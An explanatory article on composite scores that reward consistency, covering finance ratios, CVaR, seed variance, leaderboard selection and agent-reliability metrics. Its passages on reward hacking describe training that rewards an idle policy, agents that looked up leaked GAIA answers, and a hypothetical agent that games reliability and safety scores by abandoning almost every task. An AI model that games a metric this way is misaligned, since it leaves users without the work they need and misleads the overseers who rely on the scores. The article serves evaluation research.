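# Composite scores that reward consistency, and how they are gamed in AI training and evaluation

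## What is a composite score, and how does it reward consistency?

A composite score combines several criteria, called components, into one number that people use to rank or train agents. An agent here is anything that makes a series of decisions and collects gains and losses from them, such as a fund manager or a program that plays a video game. The components usually cover total gain, worst-case loss and stability, which is how little the results vary between attempts. Combining them is meant to rank an agent that does well steadily above one that did well once. Investors have scored performance this way since the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers later adopted several of their formulas.

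The total alone can mislead because it depends heavily on chance. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) used historical US market data to test share-trading agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind modern chatbots. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. If each model is run only once, a ranking by returns therefore partly reflects which seeds were used.

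### Two agents over ten episodes

Suppose two agents attempt the same task ten times. Each attempt, from start to finish, is an episode.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spiky agent | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 30 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The spiky agent has the higher total gain, 20 to 18, and therefore the higher mean, which is the total divided by ten. The steady agent ranks first on every measure of loss or spread.

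| Criterion | Steady agent | Spiky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 18 | 20 |
| Mean gain | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Worst episode | −1 | −3 |
| Average of the worst two episodes | −1 | −3 |
| Maximum drawdown | 1 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.47 | 9.43 |
| Downside deviation | 0.45 | 1.67 |

The spiky agent leads because it gained 30 points in the fifth episode. It lost 10 points over the other nine. If the gain was a lucky spike, a single large success that accounts for most of an agent's total gain and is unlikely to recur, the next ten episodes will probably look like the nine poor ones. But it may not have been luck, because some sound strategies usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. Ten episodes are too few to tell the difference, and a score that rewards consistency in effect treats the gain as luck.

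### The components

The gain in episode t is xₜ, and the cumulative gain after t episodes is Cₜ = x₁ + … + xₜ, with C₀ = 0. Over n episodes, the two measures of gain are the total, Cₙ, and the mean, m = Cₙ / n.

The simplest measure of worst-case loss is the minimum, the lowest single xₜ. It misses losses that build up slowly. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall of cumulative gain from an earlier peak, catches them:

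maximum drawdown = the largest value, over all t, of (highest Cₛ up to time t) − Cₜ

The spiky agent's cumulative gain runs −2, −1, −4, −4, 26, 25, 23, 24, 21, 20. Its peak is 26 and its lowest later point is 20, so the drawdown is 6, although the agent never lost more than 3 in a single episode. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) describes the quantity as a measure of how sustained losses can be. Investors usually state it as a percentage of the peak, which works for a portfolio that starts with money in it but not for a running total that starts at zero.

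Between the single worst episode and the whole record lies CVaR, conditional value at risk: the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it on losses, in two steps. First choose a probability β, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and find the smallest amount that the loss stays within with that probability. This threshold is the value at risk. CVaR is the expected loss in the cases beyond the threshold. Stated for gains, with α for the bad fraction:

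CVaR = average of x over the cases where x is at or below its α-quantile

With α at 20%, CVaR averages the two worst of ten episodes, which gives −1 for the steady agent and −3 for the spiky one. With α at 5%, CVaR equals the minimum, because 5% of ten episodes is only half an episode. When α is small, CVaR needs many episodes to provide more information than the minimum does.

Stability is a matter of spread. The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their own mean, in either direction:

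σ = √[ (1/n) Σ (xₜ − m)² ]

Downside deviation counts only shortfalls below a target τ, which is often zero:

σ_d = √[ (1/n) Σ min(xₜ − τ, 0)² ]

Standard deviation and downside deviation differ a good deal on the spiky agent. Without its one success, in the fifth episode, its standard deviation drops from 9.43 to 1.45, slightly below the steady agent's. By this measure, almost all of its instability comes from that success. Downside deviation leaves the success out and is calculated from the six losing episodes instead.

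Some people set n in the downside formula to the number of bad periods instead of the number of all periods. Red Rock Capital, a hedge fund, compares two series of shortfalls, (0, 0, 0, −10) and (−10, −10, −10, −10). Leaving out the zeros gives both series a downside deviation of 10, so an agent that fails one time in four looks as risky as one that fails every time. Including them gives 5 and 10. *AI-Trader* (2025), a benchmark of language-model agents in live markets, divides by all periods.

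### The usual combinations

A weighted sum is the most direct way to merge components: multiply each by a coefficient and add, with a minus sign for anything undesirable. A common special case has only two terms, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, m − λσ, where λ sets the price of instability. (At λ = 0 the spiky agent wins again; the weights decide a good deal.)

When results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the penalty λσ can be interpreted in terms of CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR then equals the mean loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For the worst 5% of cases the multiple is about 2.06, so the agent's average result in those cases is m − 2.06σ. This formula gives −1.2 for the steady agent, close to its actual worst result of −1. It gives about −17 for the spiky agent, which never lost more than 3 in an episode. The formula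 fails there because a lucky spike doesn't fit the normal distribution, so σ is no longer a guide to losses.

The remaining combinations are ratios, and they come from finance. William Sharpe introduced his in 1966. It divides the average gain above a riskless rate r, what an investor could earn without taking any risk, by the standard deviation:

Sharpe ratio = (m − r) / σ

Outside finance there is rarely a risk-free rate, so r is zero. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which presents a live leaderboard of trading agents, also sets r to zero.

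The Sharpe ratio limits how much one lucky spike can raise an agent's score. If an agent earns S in one of n episodes and nothing in the others, its mean is S/n and its standard deviation is S√(n − 1)/n. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels S and leaves 1/√(n − 1), which is one third for ten episodes. The spiky agent loses money between successes, so its ratio stays below one third however large its spike grows, while the steady agent scores 1.22.

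The drawback is that the Sharpe ratio treats unexpectedly high returns as risk. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, notes that it penalises upside and downside swings equally and considers it unsuitable for investments with lopsided returns. She also cautions that the related information ratio, which measures gains against a market index, cannot show whether an agent's result came from small persistent gains or one extreme event. A consistency score can therefore reduce the credit given for a spike without showing that one occurred.

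The Sortino ratio answers the complaint about upside swings. In CFA Institute's *The Sortino Ratio*, the investor's minimum acceptable return replaces the riskless rate and downside deviation replaces the standard deviation:

Sortino ratio = (m − τ) / σ_d

That also removes the ceiling. If the spiky agent's fifth episode had brought 78 instead of 30, its Sortino ratio would have passed the steady agent's. The ratio is fairer to large gains whether they come from skill or luck.

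The Calmar ratio divides the average yearly return by the maximum drawdown, typically over the last 36 months. The maximum drawdown can grow but never shrink as the record gets longer. CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios* (2013) therefore restricts comparisons to portfolios measured over exactly the same period, and Magdon-Ismail and Atiya proposed scaling laws for records of different lengths.

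The two agents' scores are below, with r and τ set to zero and the Calmar ratio calculated per episode instead of per year.

| Composite score | Steady agent | Spiky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total + worst episode − drawdown − standard deviation | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| Mean − ½ × standard deviation | 1.07 | −2.72 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.22 | 0.21 |
| Sortino ratio | 4.02 | 1.20 |
| Calmar ratio | 1.80 | 0.33 |

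All five reverse the order that total gain produced. Ratios also have a weakness that doesn't show up in these numbers. An agent that earns only 0.01 in every episode has a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *StockBench*, built a composite score of this kind for language models. Each model started with $100,000 in simulated money and traded 20 large US shares over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025, in three runs with different seeds. The components were final return, maximum drawdown and the Sortino ratio. Since these come in different units, Chen and colleagues converted each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model lies above or below the average of the field, and then averaged the three, with drawdown counting against the model:

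score = [ z(return) − z(drawdown) + z(Sortino) ] / 3

A version of Qwen3 had the highest return, 2.5%, but came fourth in the published ranking. Recomputing the formula from the published figures puts it lower still, behind five other models. Kimi-K2 came first, with a return of 1.9% and a drawdown of 11.8%, compared with Qwen3's 14.9%. Lower down, three models had lower returns and Sortino ratios than a passive portfolio that bought and held all 20 shares, but ranked above it because their drawdowns were smaller. The score worked as its designers intended, but it is less clear whether the top-ranked model was the better trader. Kimi-K2's and Qwen3's returns differ by 0.6 points, and Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.7 points for Kimi-K2's return alone.

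### Ranking finished agents and training new ones

Much of the work on composite scores in AI concerns reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Its actions earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely. Designers' goals are usually hard to write as a formula, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as points in a game.

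A composite score can enter this process at two places. In evaluation, researchers compute it for existing agents and compare the results, without changing the agents. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of measures designed for this purpose. They cover variation within one training run, between training runs, and between repeated attempts by a finished policy. For each kind of variation, the set includes a measure of spread and a measure of the bad tail, which uses CVaR. Two of the measures follow an agent while it is still learning: the average of its sharpest drops from one checkpoint to the next, and CVaR applied to drawdown. These two are still evaluation, because researchers calculate them from the learning curve and don't use them in the reward.

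Chan and colleagues measured spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, instead of the standard deviation, because training results are often far from a bell curve. For the two agents above, it is 1 and 2.75, and the lucky spike doesn't affect it. They compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. This supports measuring consistency separately. They recommend reporting every measure, since each can expose a different weakness. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on their measures.

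*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control in simulation, merged the spread and risk measures into one reliability score and included it in an overall ranking. The ranking closely resembled the one without the reliability score, and the same algorithm came first in both. The paper treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it also means that adding the score changed little in this case.

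A composite score can also serve as the reward itself, in which case the training algorithm changes the agent until the score rises. An evaluation compares a limited number of agents, so a flaw in the formula does harm only if one of them happens to benefit from it. Training is much more likely to exploit such a flaw, because it searches through a vast number of possible policies and keeps whatever scores higher, for whatever reason. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people or programs optimise it. In training, this takes the form of reward hacking, where the agent raises its proxy reward while what the designers want gets worse.

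Suppose the score in the two-agent example is the mean minus 1.5 times the standard deviation. The steady agent gets −0.40 and the spiky agent −12.15, so the formula ranks them correctly. But it can fail as a reward if training starts from the steady agent. A policy that does nothing earns zero in every episode and scores 0, which beats −0.40. Training can therefore raise the score by teaching the agent to do nothing, even though its total gain falls from 18 to zero. There may be a better policy that earns 3 in every episode, but the idle one is far easier to find.

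In practice the two uses overlap. Evaluating a thousand agents and keeping only the highest-scoring one also optimises the score, though less strongly than a training algorithm would. Fund managers can also adapt to the score used to evaluate them. They know which ratio their clients look at, and some have learned to produce a steady record without the skill it is supposed to indicate.

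## Can a composite score tell skill from luck?

A consistency score can rank the wrong agent first even when nobody games it, because every component comes from a limited number of episodes, and ten more episodes would give different numbers. In the statistical sense, an agent's skill is the average gain it would settle at over a very long record, and luck is the difference between that average and the one measured.

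### The Sharpe ratio as a significance test

To judge whether an average differs from zero, statisticians divide it by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it. The result is the t-statistic. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, so the t-statistic is the Sharpe ratio (with a riskless rate of zero) multiplied by √n, as R/Finance's *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* sets out:

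t = √n × (m / σ)

Here σ is calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. If the denominator is n, as in the two-agent example, the factor is √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten episodes.

The steady agent in that example had a Sharpe ratio of 1.22, which gives a t-statistic of 3.7. If gains follow a bell curve, an agent with no skill does that well in about one of every 400 ten-episode records. The spiky agent had a higher total, but its Sharpe ratio of 0.21 gives a t-statistic of only 0.64. An unskilled agent exceeds that more than a quarter of the time, so the spiky agent's record is hardly evidence of skill.

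A total that comes from a single episode cannot pass this test. Its Sharpe ratio is at most 1/√(n − 1), so t is at most 1, and researchers usually look for a value of about 2. An agent whose strategy really does succeed once in ten episodes gets the same low score until it has had time to succeed more often.

The ratio is itself an estimate, with a chance error of its own. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the size of that error under several assumptions. In the simplest case, where the T periods are independent and follow a bell curve, the approximate standard error of a ratio S is:

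standard error = √[ (1 + S²/2) / T ]

For the steady agent, with S = 1.22 and T = 10, this gives a standard error of 0.42. Its true ratio could plausibly be anywhere within two standard errors, from 0.4 to 2.1. The spiky agent's standard error is 0.32, for a range of −0.4 to 0.9. The gap between the two ratios is 1.01, with a standard error of 0.53, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ten episodes are enough to suggest that the steady agent has some skill, but not quite enough to show that it is better than the spiky one.

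Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes a bell curve. Slides published by QWAFAFEW (2017), a society of quantitative investors, give a more general version, which Mertens derived in 2002:

standard error = √[ (1 + S²/2 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 3)S²/4) / T ]

The skewness γ₃ is negative when the largest deviations from the average are losses. The kurtosis γ₄ measures how heavy the tails are, and is 3 for a bell curve. The steady agent usually gains 2 or 3 and occasionally loses 1, so its skewness is −1.2, and its standard error rises from 0.42 to 0.56. The spiky agent's standard error falls to 0.23. Ten episodes are too few to estimate skewness precisely, but the direction of these changes matters because the simple formula understates the standard error for agents that earn steadily and occasionally lose, and a consistency score tends to rank those agents highest.

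In finance, the chance error in a measured Sharpe ratio is large compared with any realistic skill. In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) expects true ratios of at most about 0.16 per day, or 2.5 per year. The chance error is about 0.06 per day with one year of daily data and 0.02 with ten years. By the same reasoning, a manager with a true yearly ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of data before the expected measured ratio is two standard errors above zero. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) describes inference from the ratio as routinely flawed, and the first pitfall it lists is reporting the ratio without its statistical significance.

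### The best of many unskilled agents

These calculations apply to a single agent chosen before anyone saw its results. Usually, people try many agents and report the best one, which greatly raises the chance that luck alone would produce a high score.

Take 100 agents with no skill and let each play ten episodes. Their true ratios are all zero, but the measured ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.32. Pav gives an approximation for the expected best of k such agents over n episodes:

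expected best = (1/√n) × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(ke)) ]

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 100 agents the bracket comes to 2.53, and dividing by √10 gives 0.80. The winner's t-statistic would be 2.4, so it would pass an ordinary test for skill. For records this short the true figure is higher, roughly 1.1, because a standard deviation estimated from ten episodes is sometimes much too small. The best of 100 unskilled agents would match the steady agent's 1.22 in more than a fifth of such contests.

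The standard correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for selection among many trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It measures how far a ratio stands above what luck would have given the winner, instead of above zero:

DSR = Φ[ (S − S₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) ]

S₀, the hurdle, is the expected best ratio among the N trials if none of them had any skill. The square root in the denominator is Mertens's correction again, and Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Values above 0.95 conventionally count as evidence of skill. With a hurdle of zero, the steady agent scores 0.98. If somebody had picked it as the best of 100 agents, the hurdle would be 0.80 and the same record would score 0.77.

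The number of trials, N, is hard to establish from outside, and automated search makes it large. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tests trading strategies, had logged 545 trials by the time it evaluated the strategies it had registered in advance. Over 139 test days, that set a hurdle of 0.26 per day, well above the 0.16 that Pav considers realistic, and none of its portfolios came close. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) used a language model to search for strategies and took N from a log of every distinct version tested, not from an author's estimate. But a near-copy of a strategy adds less than a full extra chance of a lucky result. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore estimates an effective number of independent trials, which again requires some judgement.

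Another approach keeps the winner but lowers its ratio. Pav compared several such corrections on simulated strategies and got the best results across many settings from James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls the winning ratio towards the average of all candidates. The more widely the candidates differ, the weaker the pull. If 100 candidates differ no more than luck would explain, the winner's ratio shrinks almost all the way to the average. If the variance of their ratios is twice what luck explains, the winner keeps about half of its lead over the average. When the simulated strategies fell into two groups, good and bad, subtracting the best ratio expected from luck alone gave smaller errors than shrinkage. Pav cautions that he tried only a handful of configurations.

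### Selection on AI leaderboards

Developers of language models have the same opportunity. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people submit a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, found that some companies had tested several private variants of a model and published the score of only one. The audit counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants and then released a model that took second place.

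Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model as an experiment. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues are less clear about how much a company could gain from submitting many variants. They report their simulation's result as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

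Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It pointed out that the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen spread, which determines the size of the gain, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It denied favoring large companies, saying that any provider may test as many variants as the site can handle. It noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the study's researchers work. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

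Arena is right about the identical copies, but this doesn't answer the objection. A 17-point difference between identical models is pure chance, and a company that may publish only the higher score benefits from that chance. Arena's better argument is that votes keep coming in after release. Luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to new ones, so this part of the advantage fades. A variant that Arena's voters really do prefer will keep its lead, though. Arena considers that useful because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will tune models to the site instead of improving them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that an early response from Arena had skipped the point he found most interesting, that companies could try dozens of variants and leave the losing scores unpublished.

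The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows providers to test several variants before release, but a score based on votes from that period counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This safeguard addresses the part of the score that comes from luck, without showing readers how many variants a company tried.

Outsiders also can't simply correct for 27 tries, because variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 variants offer about as many chances of a lucky high score as 5 to 19 independent models would, depending on how similar the variants are. Since outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried or how similar they were, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be with a published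 lead still statistically significant. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average over several tests. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be significant even if the company had tried only one model.

They examined variants of one model using a combined score that gave equal weight to two tests, GSM8K (1,319 maths problems) and MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions). GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the chance variation in the combined score, because an average over few questions is noisier than an average over many. Most of the luck in a composite score can therefore come from the component with the fewest observations. A worst-case component is an obvious candidate, because the worst episode is a single observation however long the record is.

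Selection also inflates the top score on a leaderboard when nobody hides anything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. Scaling that gap to 500 tasks, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2%, shared by two models, was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. There was not enough data to rank the 13 models in the leading group against one another.

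Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Adding tasks also reduces the excess, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

### Differences between training runs

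In reinforcement learning, luck also affects training. *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation* (Djomo Goïmba, 2026) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent to divide money among five large US technology-oriented shares. The study trained the agent five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested each version on the same 412 trading days.

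| Seed | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | 29.4% |
| 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | 31.0% |
| 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 32.5% |
| 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |

Across five seeds, the agent's mean return was 48.2%, with a standard deviation of 51.0 points. A portfolio that kept equal amounts in all five shares earned 33.6%. The agent's lead is about 15 points, but the standard error of its mean return is larger, at about 25 points. Its mean Sharpe ratio was 0.79, below all four of the simple strategies that Djomo Goïmba used for comparison, which scored between 0.81 and 0.94. A researcher who had run only seed 456 would have reported a return of 132.6% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.78.

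A consistency score would not have given that researcher any warning. The standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio measures how much returns vary from day to day within one run, and does not indicate what another seed would have produced. The maximum drawdown would have helped even less, because it was close to 30% for every seed and smallest for the one that lost money. Any score that combines return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown with sensible weights would have ranked seed 456 first and made it look more trustworthy than its return alone did.

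The study shows how much a single run can mislead, as do the differences between seeds that Wang found in trading agents built on language models. But Djomo Goïmba tested only five shares over one period and did not tune the algorithm much, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails at investing in general.

The remedy is to measure consistency across runs as well as within them, as the reliability measures of Chan and colleagues do. Within a run, their CVaR of drawdown uses several bad stretches instead of only the deepest, as maximum drawdown does. Across runs, they apply CVaR to the runs' final performance. For the five seeds above, the average of the worst two is −0.65%, compared with a mean of 48.2% for all five.

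In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues argued that researchers who can do only a few runs should report a range for the average instead of a single figure. The range comes from recalculating the average thousands of times, each time on runs drawn at random from those available, with repeats allowed. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the results so that one exceptional run cannot inflate the average. Dropping the best and worst of the five seeds, for example, lowers the mean return from 48% to 40%. But the interquartile mean discards disastrous runs along with lucky ones, so it cannot replace CVaR.

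*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* measures spread over time and between training runs. It also uses CVaR over repeated attempts by the trained agent, because measures based on the middle of the distribution cut off the tails. Djomo Goïmba calculated ranges by resampling the results from his five seeds, but he uses them only to describe how unstable the results were, because five runs are too few for a formal conclusion. He wants several seeds and several simple strategies for comparison to become the minimum standard in financial reinforcement learning, where he finds that many studies still report a single favourable run.

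### Losses outside the record

More runs and an honest count of trials reduce the role of luck, but they only help with events that have happened at least once. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

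(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After ten clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the approximation gives 30%). It takes about 300 clean trials to lower the bound to 1%, and 3,000 to reach 0.1%. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the situations the agent will face later. Several hundred trading days from a single rising market provide much less evidence than several hundred independent trials.

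The bound limits how often a failure may occur, but not how large the loss can be. Suppose an agent normally performs like the steady agent but has a 10% chance in each episode of losing 20. It loses about 0.4 per episode on average, but it has a 35% chance of getting through ten episodes without the large loss, and its record would then look just like the steady agent's. Mertens's correction doesn't help, because a loss that hasn't happened yet doesn't affect the measured skewness. The Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown and CVaR would then be the same for both agents, whether the risk was accidental or someone had designed the strategy to hide it.

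## How is consistency measured in AI agents built on language models?

Tests of language-model agents often record only whether an attempt succeeded. Drawdown and downside deviation are of little use for pass-or-fail results, so researchers give the agent the same task several times and check whether it succeeds every time. The outcomes can differ between attempts because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

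### pass@k and pass^k

There are two common ways to score k attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Programmers were the first to use pass@k, because they can run tests on many attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where there is no second attempt to fall back on. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p:

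pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark averages these over many tasks, so pass^k also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across those tasks. The three agents below all succeed in 90% of their attempts.

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 1.00 | 0.58 |
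| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The third agent is the most consistent, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it, whereas any task given to the first agent may fail at any time.

To estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes, it is tempting to raise c/n to the power k, but on average this gives too high a figure. Yao and colleagues count groups of attempts instead:

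pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts, 9 of the 45 groups of eight contain only successes, so the task scores 0.20. If all ten attempts succeed, the task scores 1. Over many tasks with a true success rate of 90%, these scores average 0.43, the correct value, while the simpler method would average 0.55.

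In τ-bench, an agent serves a customer played by another language model, looking up and changing database records while following the company's policy. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in about 61% of attempts on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have succeeded reliably on a fair number of tasks and inconsistently, rarely or never on the others.

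*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency separately by dividing pass^3 by the ordinary success rate. The ratio is the chance that two more attempts at a randomly chosen task succeed, given that the first did. It doesn't reflect how many tasks the agent can do, so an agent that solves only the same tenth of the tasks every time gets a perfect 1, even though its pass^3 is 0.1.

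### Twelve measures of reliability

Success on repeated attempts is only one part of what users mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve metrics in four groups. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | Calculation | In overall score? |
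|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded | Yes |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action | Yes |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer length | Yes |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities | Yes |
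| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Yes |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces | Yes |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions | Yes |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | No |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success had a higher stated confidence than a failure | No |
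| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 | Yes |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | No |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity in tasks with a violation | No |

The overall score is a plain average of three groups:

consistency = (outcome + average of the two action metrics + resources) / 3

robustness = (faults + environment + prompt) / 3

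reliability = (consistency + robustness + Brier score) / 3

Calibration and discrimination stay out because the Brier score already reflects both, as Princeton's *Methodology*, the project's guide to its metrics, explains.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out for a different reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average, so they report safety separately and treat any decline as breaking a hard limit. Their safety score is itself an average, however:

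safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Severe violations count as 1 and minor ones as 0.25. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Readers need to see how many violations were severe, even when the score is reported separately.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In separate tests, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent to rate its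 confidence after finishing, and had a language model look for violations. Where they could, they turned off random word choice, which they acknowledge may make the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run, and some were much less accurate when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA newer models were no better at identifying their own wrong answers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

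Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because every agent scored at least 0.84 on robustness, which makes up a third of the total and so left little room for improvement.

The published scores also differ from those in the first version of the paper, from February 2026. That version mistakenly gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all five runs agreed, and four readers pointed out the error. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The team also closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark. Leaks like these can inflate consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer tends to succeed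 every time.

### An agent that always fails

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, as Princeton's guide acknowledges. This is because the metric is meant to measure reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can work around them.

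The other components don't correct for this. Suppose an agent solves one of the 26 airline tasks in the same way every time, even when tools fail or the wording changes. It gives up on the other 25 immediately and reports zero confidence in them. Its runs never differ, its confidence is always right and its accuracy never falls, so it scores a perfect 1 for reliability. It also gets a perfect safety score, because it does almost nothing. Its accuracy is 4%. (If it failed the last task too, its robustness would be undefined, because the formula divides by normal accuracy.)

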